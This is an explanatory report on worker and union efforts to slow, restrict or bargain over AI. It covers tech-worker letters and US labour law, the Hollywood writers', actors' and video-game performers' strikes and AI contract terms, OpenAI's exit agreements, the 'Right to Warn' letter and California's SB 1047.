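# Worker-led calls to pause or slow AI: what they asked for and how they were received

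## Who has asked for AI to be slowed, and what power they have

Since 2018, and much more often since 2023, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people whose jobs it changes have organized to slow it, restrict it or gain a say in how employers use it. Staff at Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed letters against particular government contracts. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Dockers, casino workers and car workers have brought AI into contract talks, and in 2026 employees of the companies that train the most capable models publicly raised the speed of AI development as an issue.

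Most of these people wanted something narrower than a pause, pacing or a moratorium. A pause is a temporary halt to building or using some kind of AI system. Some asked for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI advances, with the option to slow down but no need to do so now. Others wanted a moratorium, a halt that the law imposes until certain conditions are met.

### Four kinds of demand

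Some workers try to stop or delay a technology. In early 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive US military contracts. Silbermann, then a Harvard law student, recounts the refusal in a history of such protests. Other workers accept that a technology will exist but want to forbid certain uses of it. Amazon employees, for example, demanded that the company stop supplying facial recognition to American police. A union may instead ask for a say before the technology arrives. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas won a contract that requires employers to bargain in good faith over any decision to bring AI into the workplace. The contract also raises severance pay and benefits for anyone who loses work to new technology.

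Real campaigns mix these aims. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockers' union on the US east coast, negotiated a ban on fully automated equipment, which stops a technology in order to save jobs. It is still useful to identify which of the four aims a campaign had, because a company can grant one without granting the others. For example, it can offer better severance pay without delaying a product.

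Demands also differ in whether they concern development, meaning the training and improvement of AI systems, or deployment, meaning their use in products or workplaces. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police for a year. This limited deployment, but Amazon's engineers could keep improving the software. The dockers' ban keeps certain machines out of certain ports, but robotics firms can still build better ones. Conversely, if every laboratory stopped training new models, the existing ones would stay on sale, and employers could keep replacing translators or call-centre staff with them.

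Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, blurs the line between deploying AI and developing it. A company that uses its latest model to design the next one is deploying AI in its own offices, and this speeds up development. A rule about workplace tools could in principle cover such research, though most workplace rules were not written with it in mind.

### The people who make the demands

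Researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general models, know what the systems can do before the public does, and their employers compete to hire them. Many more people have other technology jobs, such as selling cloud services or designing products, whose work may not involve training models. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 US organisers from this wider tech workforce, including engineers and product managers, and describe a movement that seeks better working conditions and protests against employers' unethical practices.

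The balance between those motives has shifted. The online magazine Tech Policy Press quotes Mazo's account of two waves of organising. The first, from about 2014 to 2019, focused on outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. The second, from 2019 to 2022, looked more like ordinary trade unionism. Mazo says the first wave caused the second, because workers who protested on social questions mostly met retaliation or silence and concluded that they and their bosses did not share goals.

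Data labellers and content moderators support AI products by tagging images, grading chatbots' answers and removing violent material from social networks, usually as employees of an outsourcing firm. Contract staff have made up most of Alphabet's global workforce since 2018, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also covered the case of Levario, a team leader at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI. A labour complaint alleges that GlobalLogic fired Levario for raising pay issues. Such workers often have trouble establishing who their employer is. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces US labour law, ruled that Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex must both bargain with a union of writers and design analysts. An NLRB official had certified the union's election in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint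 Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that the ruling lets Google begin contesting its status as a joint employer in court.

Workers in other trades, such as nurses, screenwriters and dockers, encounter AI only when an employer deploys it, and they have no influence over what OpenAI trains next. Many of them have unions and contracts, which staff at AI companies mostly lack, so the workers with the strongest legal tools are the furthest from AI development.

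A letter from Kenya shows the data workers' position most plainly. On 22 May 2024, before Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, 97 data labellers, content moderators and AI workers in Nairobi wrote to President Joe Biden. *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024), put online by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, describes people who watch murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day, many of them for less than $2 an hour and without proper mental health care.

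The signatories asked to take part in US–Kenyan trade negotiations and to read the drafts. They wanted any trade agreement to forbid union busting and to hold American companies in Kenya to international labour conventions, with real penalties. They also asked that workers be able to pursue American technology companies in US courts for abuses committed abroad, and that negotiators respect Kenya's constitution and sovereignty. They did not ask for AI to be slowed. They wanted more American technology jobs in Kenya, writing, "We need these jobs, but not jobs at any cost." Their closest point to a safety argument was that companies that sack experienced moderators and labellers also lose the knowledge that keeps users safe.

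These workers had little leverage, because a strike is little threat to an employer that can move the work to another country. They said that Facebook's moderators in Kenya all lost their jobs after trying to form a union, and that in March 2024 Remotasks, which supplied labelled data to the American firm Scale AI, left the country overnight with wages unpaid.

### What a letter, a strike or a contract can force

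An open letter binds nobody, but it can work by embarrassing a company or showing lawmakers how many people hold a view. The best-known open letter calling for AI to be slowed came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, not from a workers' organisation. Published in March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no pause followed.

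In its next letter, in October 2025, the institute went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. It also reported the main objection, made by the policy writer Dean Ball and others, that the letter gave no details of how to carry out such a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can prompt people to work the details out. Both points seem right, and both explain why a letter rarely stops anything by itself.

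A petition to an employer has the same weakness, though the employer at least knows that the signatories do its work. A strike or walkout puts more pressure on the employer by stopping that work. Some 20,000 Google workers walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct claims, and Google then gave up forced arbitration in harassment and assault cases, as Fortune (2021) reported. Earlier that year, after staff protests, Google had said it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. A company can reverse such concessions whenever it chooses. In the United States, an employer cannot legally fire people for a lawful strike over pay, but it can hire permanent replacements for them.

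Collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate an enforceable contract, is the only tool here that binds a company to its promise. It requires a union that most of the relevant workers support. The Alphabet Workers Union, which wants Google to work only on technology that serves the public good, had about 900 members among Alphabet's 135,000 employees in 2021. As a "minority union", it could not force the company to negotiate a contract.

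Lobbying for a law is slower than bargaining for a contract, but a law also binds companies whose staff never organised. A worker who resigns withdraws only one person's labour, but can then speak more freely unless bound by an agreement not to criticise the company. Even executives who agree with their staff cannot simply arrange a slowdown with rival firms, because competition law may forbid it.

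### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs most private workplaces in the United States. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in concerted activity, which means acting together for "mutual aid or protection". Employees have this right even without a union. According to the NLRB's *Employee Rights*, it covers two colleagues who press their employer for better pay, and one employee who brings a group's complaint to management. Employees may circulate a petition, refuse as a group to work in unsafe conditions or take workplace problems to the press, and the employer may not sack, discipline or threaten them for it. Under the NLRB's *Concerted Activity* guidance, they lose the protection if they say something egregiously offensive or knowingly and maliciously false, or if they publicly disparage the employer's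 products without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute. An engineer who tells a newspaper that the company's new model is dangerous, without mentioning a labour dispute, comes close to losing protection for that last reason.

Independent contractors and public employees fall outside the Act, and so do supervisors, roughly those who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other staff. Congress wrote the exclusion of supervisors into the text, and courts and the NLRB added managers. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974), a case about a manufacturer's purchasing staff, the NLRB argued that the Act covered managers unless a union would create a conflict of interest in their jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and excluded all managers, reasoning that people who make and carry out an employer's policy belong on the employer's side in bargaining.

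The U.S. Supreme Court then applied the exclusion to professionals in its 1980 decision on Yeshiva University. It treated professors as managers because their authority over academic matters was absolute, and held that professionals may lose coverage when they help to develop and implement their employer's policy. This poses little risk to rank-and-file engineers, but a research lead who decides which models to train, or who writes the company's safety rules, might well count as a manager. People in such roles who have more say over the pace of development have weaker legal protection if they join colleagues in protesting it.

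For workers the Act covers, the purpose of the protest matters most. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read "mutual aid or protection" broadly but said section 7 does not protect causes too remote from employees' interests as employees. The NLRB's lawyers applied that test to Microsoft in July 2026. Microsoft employees had launched a petition in May 2024 asking the company to end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government and making one further demand about the safety and free speech of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Months later, two employees held a protest about Gaza on campus after security staff had repeatedly told them to move it elsewhere, and Microsoft fired them.

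NLRB lawyers concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the dismissals were lawful. The protest aimed to change Microsoft's business relationships and raise money for relief, and an indirect link to an old petition did not make it a protest about working conditions. The employees had also argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and in turn its profits and their pay, but the lawyers found this chain of effects too weak. They added that precedent does not protect attempts to influence a firm's product or ultimate direction, even if those attempts affect its finances. The email is staff advice to a regional office and lacks the force of a Board ruling, but it matches what Silbermann had concluded years earlier about the Google and Amazon campaigns. The legal scholar Crain (2024), who also examines the Google protests, treats them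 as attempts to hold an employer to its professed mission.

Wording can therefore decide whether a signatory has legal cover. The Act protects engineers who object to a faster schedule because it brings sixty-hour weeks and layoffs, but not those who ask their company to slow down because its models may endanger the public, since that request concerns the product rather than their working conditions. A letter that makes both arguments may be protected under *Home Depot* (2024), in which the Board accepted that working conditions need only be one objective among several. The NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, intends to ask the Board to overturn that decision, according to the National Law Review's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a "Workplace" Protest?* A letter solely about public safety is still legal, but section 7 will not stop the company from punishing the people who sign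 it, who must rely on whistleblower laws, where any apply, for protection against retaliation.

### Which decisions about technology an employer must bargain over

Once a majority union exists, the employer must negotiate with it over the mandatory subjects of bargaining, chiefly wages, hours and working conditions. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, the employer must hand over relevant information the union requests and bargain until the two sides agree or reach an overall impasse. After a genuine impasse, the employer may impose terms it had already offered. The duty to bargain therefore gives the union time and information but no veto. Only a signed contract gives the union more power, because the employer cannot change its terms midway without the union's consent.

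A company need not bargain with its union over a change in the "scope and direction" of its business, though it must still bargain over how the change affects staff. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before it replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save money. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a company could shut down part of its operations without bargaining over that decision.

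An employer may have to bargain with its union over some uses of AI but not others. A firm that has software do its clerks' existing work more cheaply resembles the employer in Fibreboard, which had to bargain, while a firm that uses AI to invent a product it could not otherwise make is changing the direction of its business. Many employers will have both reasons at once, and as of early 2026 the NLRB had not ruled on a layoff that AI caused. Training a larger model is a much clearer case because the decision concerns what the company makes, so even a fully unionised AI laboratory could refuse to bargain over it.

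The duty to bargain has some force for ordinary workplace tools. In Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chairman who now advises employers, said that a unionised firm must bargain before it installs a system that changes working conditions. The bargaining must cover both the tool and the use of what it records, for instance as grounds for discipline. He added that this applies only where there is a union. Many contracts also contain a clause that reserves certain decisions to management. Under current Board law, such a clause gives up the union's right to bargain over AI only if it does so clearly and unmistakably.

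Carey has argued in litigation for replacing that standard with an earlier test that favours employers, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Outlining Top Priorities* (2026). Since August 2026 Republicans have held three of the Board's four filled seats, and by tradition it takes three votes to overturn a precedent. The general counsel also has unreviewable discretion to drop charges, as Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) points out, so a union with a good case may never get a hearing. Labour's allies want Congress to strengthen collective bargaining instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (30 November 2026) argues that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against job losses, and asks for the PRO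 Act, a bill that would strengthen their bargaining rights.

In Germany, staff in any private workplace with five or more employees may elect a works council, a body separate from the union. The employer must tell the council about planned uses of AI in good time and discuss the consequences with it. The employer also needs the council's agreement to use technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes much workplace AI. If the two sides deadlock, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, whereas an American employer could go ahead alone. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study to argue that stronger worker rights push firms towards AI that complements employees' skills. German works councils have no comparable power over which products a company sells or which models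 it trains.

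## The Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes over AI

Film and television is one of the few American industries in which unions bargain over AI for a whole trade at once. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA each negotiate a contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. Both unions struck in 2023 over pay, working conditions and AI, and both won enforceable limits on how studios may use AI. Neither asked for a pause in AI development, although one of the writers' demands would have kept their scripts out of training data.

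### What the writers demanded and what they got

When talks broke down on 1 May 2023, the WGA (2023) published a table comparing its proposals with the studios' offers. The guild proposed barring AI from writing or rewriting scripts covered by its contract, barring studios from using AI output as source material for those scripts, and barring anyone from training AI on them. The AMPTP, which bargained for the studios, rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

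Most of the other issues concerned money and jobs. The guild valued its package at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. The studios' *Statement From the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* named mandatory staffing levels and guaranteed periods of employment as the main sticking points. The writers put more weight on AI. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reports that in the strike's opening days the guild cited the studios' refusal to discuss serious AI protections as a major reason for walking out. The guild's magazine, Written By, now describes AI more modestly, as "a factor" in the strike.

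The strike lasted 148 days and ended on 27 September. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the resulting AI terms. They start from the rule that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the written work that earns pay and credit.

Under the 2023 contract terms, a writer hired to fix an unpublished screenplay draft generated by AI counts as the project's first writer. Without this rule, the studio could treat the job as a rewrite, which pays less than an original script and can leave the writer without credit. It could also deny the writer "separated rights", further rights that the contract reserves for original writers. The studio can still generate the draft, but the rule removes most of the saving.

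Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies, but no company can require them to. A company must also tell writers when material it gives them contains AI-generated text. The studios agreed to meet with the guild about their use of AI, which is close to what they had offered in May.

The guild did not get its ban on training. Instead it "reserves the right to assert" that the contract or other law already forbids anyone to train AI on writers' material, which leaves the dispute to the courts. This was the only one of the three original demands that concerned the development of AI rather than its use in studios.

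Members ratified the contract almost unanimously (Fortune, 2026). The law firm McGuireWoods judged the guild "tentatively successful" in obtaining its AI demands, which is generous given that the contract did not ban AI training. VICE noted in its headline that studios could still use AI. One writer told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that every writer they knew loathed AI, but that the clause on voluntary use left room for writers to use it in the future, perhaps as a research tool.

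### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

Actors also worried that AI could copy their faces and voices. SAG-AFTRA issued its strike order on 13 July 2023 and suspended the strike on 9 November, after 118 days. According to the Authors Guild, the studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the replicas for any purpose. The studios disputed this account at the time.

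SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) summarises the actors' settlement, which covers AI in far more detail than the writers' contract. Most of the AI terms concern digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness that portray the performer in scenes they never acted. A producer making one with an actor's participation must give 48 hours' notice and get written consent, which the actor signs or initials separately from the rest of the contract. An actor who comes in only for the scan normally earns a day's pay.

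The producer generally needs further consent to use the replica, with a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do. Within the same film, this consent isn't needed if the result stays substantially as performed or scripted. For new scenes, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the actor would have needed to perform them in person and pays for those days, plus residuals (payments for reuse of the film) if the footage stays in the film. The actor gets nothing extra if they also performed in the scene in person. To use the replica in a different film, the producer must get new consent and bargain separately over pay, which can't be less than the minimum day rate.

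A studio may also acquire a replica of an actor it has not hired for the film, such as one the actor made and licenses out. The 2023 contract also required consent here but set no minimum price. It exempted uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire and some docudramas.

The right to refuse consent offers less protection to actors with little bargaining power. In its *FAQs on AI*, SAG-AFTRA tells members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a scan, and that producers already did this less openly before 2023. A star can refuse and keep the part, but a background actor may have to consent to get work. However, the union says producers may not use replicas to avoid hiring background actors or to get around the contract's minimum numbers of them.

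The weakest terms covered synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but don't resemble any particular person. A producer who wanted to cast one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union could take violations to arbitration, but could win only money. A producer needed an actor's consent to generate a character with that actor's recognisable nose or eyes by typing the actor's name into an AI system. The producers agreed only to meet regularly to discuss payment, again "if any", for using members' work to train systems that generate synthetic performers.

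On the picket lines, some members had demanded a complete ban on AI. The union said in its FAQs that it wanted guardrails instead. It explained that federal law restricts which subjects it can bargain over, and that a ban could backfire because the union has no control over companies outside the contract. It also told members that it could not win a ban on AI training in that round and that no other Hollywood guild had won one.

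Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who advised SAG-AFTRA on AI during the talks, attacked the union for accepting synthetic performers and digital doubles in place of people, according to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, conceded in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA's contract's AI language* that the deal was not perfect, but said the old contract had been a "blank page" on AI. Both had a point, because notice and bargaining do little to stop a studio determined to use a synthetic performer, but under the old contract the studio could have used one without telling anyone. In December, 78% of voting members approved the deal, well below the writers' near-unanimous vote.

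### The video-game strike

Video-game performers work under a separate SAG-AFTRA contract, and AI was the central issue in their dispute. They went on strike against the major game developers on 26 July 2024, after about 18 months of talks. During the strike, other developers could sign interim or low-budget agreements that contained the union's AI terms, and SAG-AFTRA announced that these agreements covered 80 games. The union took this as proof that its terms were achievable. The agreements show that some developers could accept the terms, but they are weaker evidence about the largest companies, which had more to lose from a precedent.

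The strike ended on 11 June 2025, after 320 days, and 95% of voting members approved the contract the next month. Employers had already conceded the principle of consent ten months into the strike. Their final offer of May 2025, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, required written consent with a reasonably specific description of the intended use.

Some terms of the video game agreement go beyond the 2023 film contract. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's reading of the full text, employers pay for a vocal replica by the line (roughly ten words). For most uses, they cannot collect consent for future games when they first hire a performer. Within 90 days of a game's release, they must also send a report saying which characters used a replica and how they calculated the pay. If a replica voices a character that talks with players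 in real time, like a chatbot, the minimum pay rises to 7.5 times the basic rate, according to ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*.

Performers can also suspend their consent for new replica material during a strike, as GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* noted. Otherwise a company could keep producing dialogue in the voices of striking performers. The contract exempts ordinary production tools, such as noise reduction and pitch adjustment, from these rules.

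### Tilly Norwood and the 2026 contracts

The writers' contract was due to expire on 1 May 2026. This time they settled without a strike, on 4 April, after three weeks of talks. According to ArcaMax, their stated aim on AI was to "expand" the 2023 protections. The guild's main concern was that studios might license its members' scripts to AI companies as training data. In December 2024, it had written to the heads of seven studios, urging them to stop what it called AI theft of writers' work.

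That demand stalled quickly, TheWrap reported. The studios cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI to argue that nobody had yet made serious income from such licences. According to the WGA summary of the contract, the 2023 terms stay, and a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The companies have no duty to pay writers or to drop the licence if the guild objects. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing would become "slightly more onerous".

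A more urgent problem for the writers was that their health fund was running short of money. The studios agreed to contribute an estimated $280 million in new funding and in return got a four-year contract instead of the usual three. Members approved it with 90.38% of the vote, and the WGA (2026) listed health funding first among its gains.

AI mattered more to the actors. In 2025 a company called Xicoia introduced Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress". According to a summary by AllMind, the union warned producers that they could not cast such a character without notice and bargaining. When talks began in February 2026, observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", as people in the industry called it. A production that used a synthetic performer would have to pay into a union fund what it would have paid a human for the role, which would remove any saving on wages. Bloomberg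 Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) reported in March that the union was seeking such a charge.

Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the idea was a non-starter, because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and did not want contract terms for a hypothetical case. The two sides agreed on a looser test. Producers state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value over both a real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor. A studio therefore cannot easily justify a synthetic performer by calling a stunt too dangerous for a person, because it could usually pay to use a replica with the actor's consent. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have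 to.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) also lists fixes to the 2023 contract. Studios could by then build a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning anyone, and the new contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones. When a replica comes from outside the production, producers must now pay the actor at least the day rate, plus residuals where a live actor would get them. From July 2027, producers will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. The 2023 deal did not require this consent.

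The actors got much the same notice clause on AI training as the writers. A producer must notify the union when it is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for a publicly available AI system. Under that wording, a studio that trained a private model on its own film library would not have to notify the union.

The actors ratified the contract with 91.42% in favor, but only 19.25% of eligible members voted. Like the writers' deal, it lasts four years, to June 2030. Some members thought that too long given how fast AI is developing, according to the entertainment newsletter The Dailies, cited in Media City Groove (2026). The union can ask for talks as particular cases arise, but it cannot renegotiate the AI terms as a whole before the contract expires unless the studios agree.

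### How much the strikes explain

The usual explanation for these terms is that writers and actors could stop production. The timing of the writers' strike supports this, because in May 2023 the studios offered only annual meetings on AI, and in September they signed binding rules. Fran Drescher, then president of SAG-AFTRA, said the video-game strike gave performers the leverage for their deal.

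Other contracts fit the explanation less well. The Directors Guild obtained contract language in 2023 that AI is not a person without striking, although it settled while the writers were on strike and may have benefited from their pressure. In 2025 advertisers agreed, without a strike, to a new commercials contract with what SAG-AFTRA (2025) called its strongest AI guardrails so far. The actors also made their 2026 gains without a strike.

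A strike can still affect a later negotiation if employers want to avoid another. In 2026 the studios opened the writers' talks with a large health-fund offer and mainly asked for a longer period of labour peace. The writers also had reasons to avoid a strike. They had lost 1,319 television jobs between 2023 and 2024, and a stoppage threatens a studio less when it is already making fewer shows. The writers' one new AI demand produced only a duty to notify.

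The cost of each demand to the studios probably mattered as much. In August 2023 the WGA (2023) calculated that its entire package would cost Disney 0.088% of annual revenue and Netflix 0.206%. Rules on AI scripts and synthetic performers cost even less, since studios were hardly using either. The studios held out against the training ban, which would have closed off a future business, and the Tilly Tax, which would have set a fixed price on one. The strikes seem to have forced the studios to negotiate over AI, and then won the terms that cost the studios least.

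AI could also make strikes less effective. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, that a studio could keep using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. The 2026 contract bans such use wherever consent is required and the actor could refuse to work, which protects strikes as the actors' main source of leverage in the next negotiations.

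### Enforcement

There is little evidence that anyone has enforced the AI clauses. When SAG-AFTRA explained the 2023 deal to members, it said it had long believed that producers must bargain over their use of replicas, but that it had no arbitration decisions on the point.

The best-documented action came from video games. In May 2025, during the strike, Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who died in 2024, had agreed to let an AI company use recordings of his voice. SAG-AFTRA said it supported the right of members and their estates to license replicas. But it filed an unfair labour practice charge with the NLRB, alleging that Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Fortnite's owner, Epic Games, had replaced the performers who used to imitate Vader without notifying the union or bargaining over terms.

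Because the charge concerned a failure to bargain, a union victory would probably have led to negotiations, not a ban on the character. Epic went further in April 2026, announcing a feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite worlds add AI characters that converse with players, according to an update to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

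Most of the WGA's public activity on AI has taken place outside its contract. Its AI page, updated in November 2026, lists court briefs, letters and endorsements of bills, including an October brief supporting the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes no grievance against a studio over AI, but it covers policy work, so it might leave one out.

Breaches may also be hard to detect. A writer who receives an outline from a studio has no reliable way to tell whether a chatbot wrote it, so the disclosure rule depends on the studio's honesty or on an insider reporting the breach. The guild asks members who encounter AI at work to contact its research department. The video-game contract addresses the problem more directly by requiring employers to report their use of replicas, whether or not a performer suspects anything.

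The 2023 film contract also let the union recover only money when a producer broke the rules on synthetic performers, and a studio could have treated the likely award as a cost of production. Under the 2026 terms, damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and any arbitration over a single synthetic role to take about a month, a long time for a production that has already booked its crew and sound stages.

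## The 2024 letters by AI company staff on the right to warn and on California's safety bill

Unlike Hollywood's writers and actors, most staff at frontier AI companies had no union contract. Until May 2024, some former OpenAI staff could not criticise the company without breaking an agreement they had signed on leaving. That year, two groups of AI company staff published open letters, neither of which asked for a pause. In June, 13 people asked AI companies to let employees warn outsiders about dangerous systems. In September, more than 100 backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and guard against disasters.

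### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox article, which reported that the ban lasted for life and that a former employee would break it just by acknowledging that it existed. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

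Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Within days, Vox obtained documents that, according to Gizmodo, bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures do not prove that Altman read every clause, but they made his denial harder to accept.

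OpenAI backed down on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to drop those terms from its standard exit paperwork. It made an exception where OpenAI and the employee had agreed not to criticise each other, which is probably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to "a majority" of past employees rather than all of them.

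The same month, OpenAI disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI after both of the team's leaders announced they were leaving. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Only five still worked at an AI company. Four were at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

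The signatories argued that AI companies had information nobody else had about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked. The companies had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, the signatories said, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

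Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. California's general statute, for example, covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals a violation of the law. If an engineer in 2024 had found that a new model gave useful help with building a biological weapon, and that the company meant to release it anyway, the engineer might have had no violation to report, because many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. A warning about a product, rather than about working conditions, would not normally count as protected concerted activity either.

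The signatories therefore asked companies to adopt four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits. This would have ruled out OpenAI's exit terms.

The second principle was a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If employees cannot verify the anonymity, they have to trust the company that it cannot trace a complaint.

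Under the third, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns about risks with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

The fourth principle went furthest. It asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and an employee and an employer in a dispute would probably disagree about this.

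None of the four principles concerned the pace of development, although Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped to organise the letter, accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. The signatories did not explain why they left speed out. Based on their argument, one reason may be that outsiders cannot judge whether a company should slow down while the company holds most of the evidence. A demand for free speech could also unite people who disagreed about what to do next. The signatories open the letter by expressing belief in AI's "unprecedented benefits" and hope that companies and governments can reduce the risks.

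Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories had offered few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that agreements with their employers might have kept the signatories from saying more. That is plausible, but they may also have had little else to report, and outsiders could not tell which was true.

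OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. Altman sat on the committee, so it was not the independent body the signatories wanted. In July, a group of former employees urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements.

### How the letter changed SB 1047

California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced in February 2024. Two weeks after the June letter was published, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill by quoting three paragraphs of the letter. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped add stronger whistleblower protections. She told LAist, in *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, that industry insiders had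 reported feeling muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

The version of the bill that the committee analysed in June protected employees who told the state attorney general that a developer was not complying with it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also protected an employee who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This clause closed the gap that the June signatories had described. It covered warnings about AI models of any size and also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

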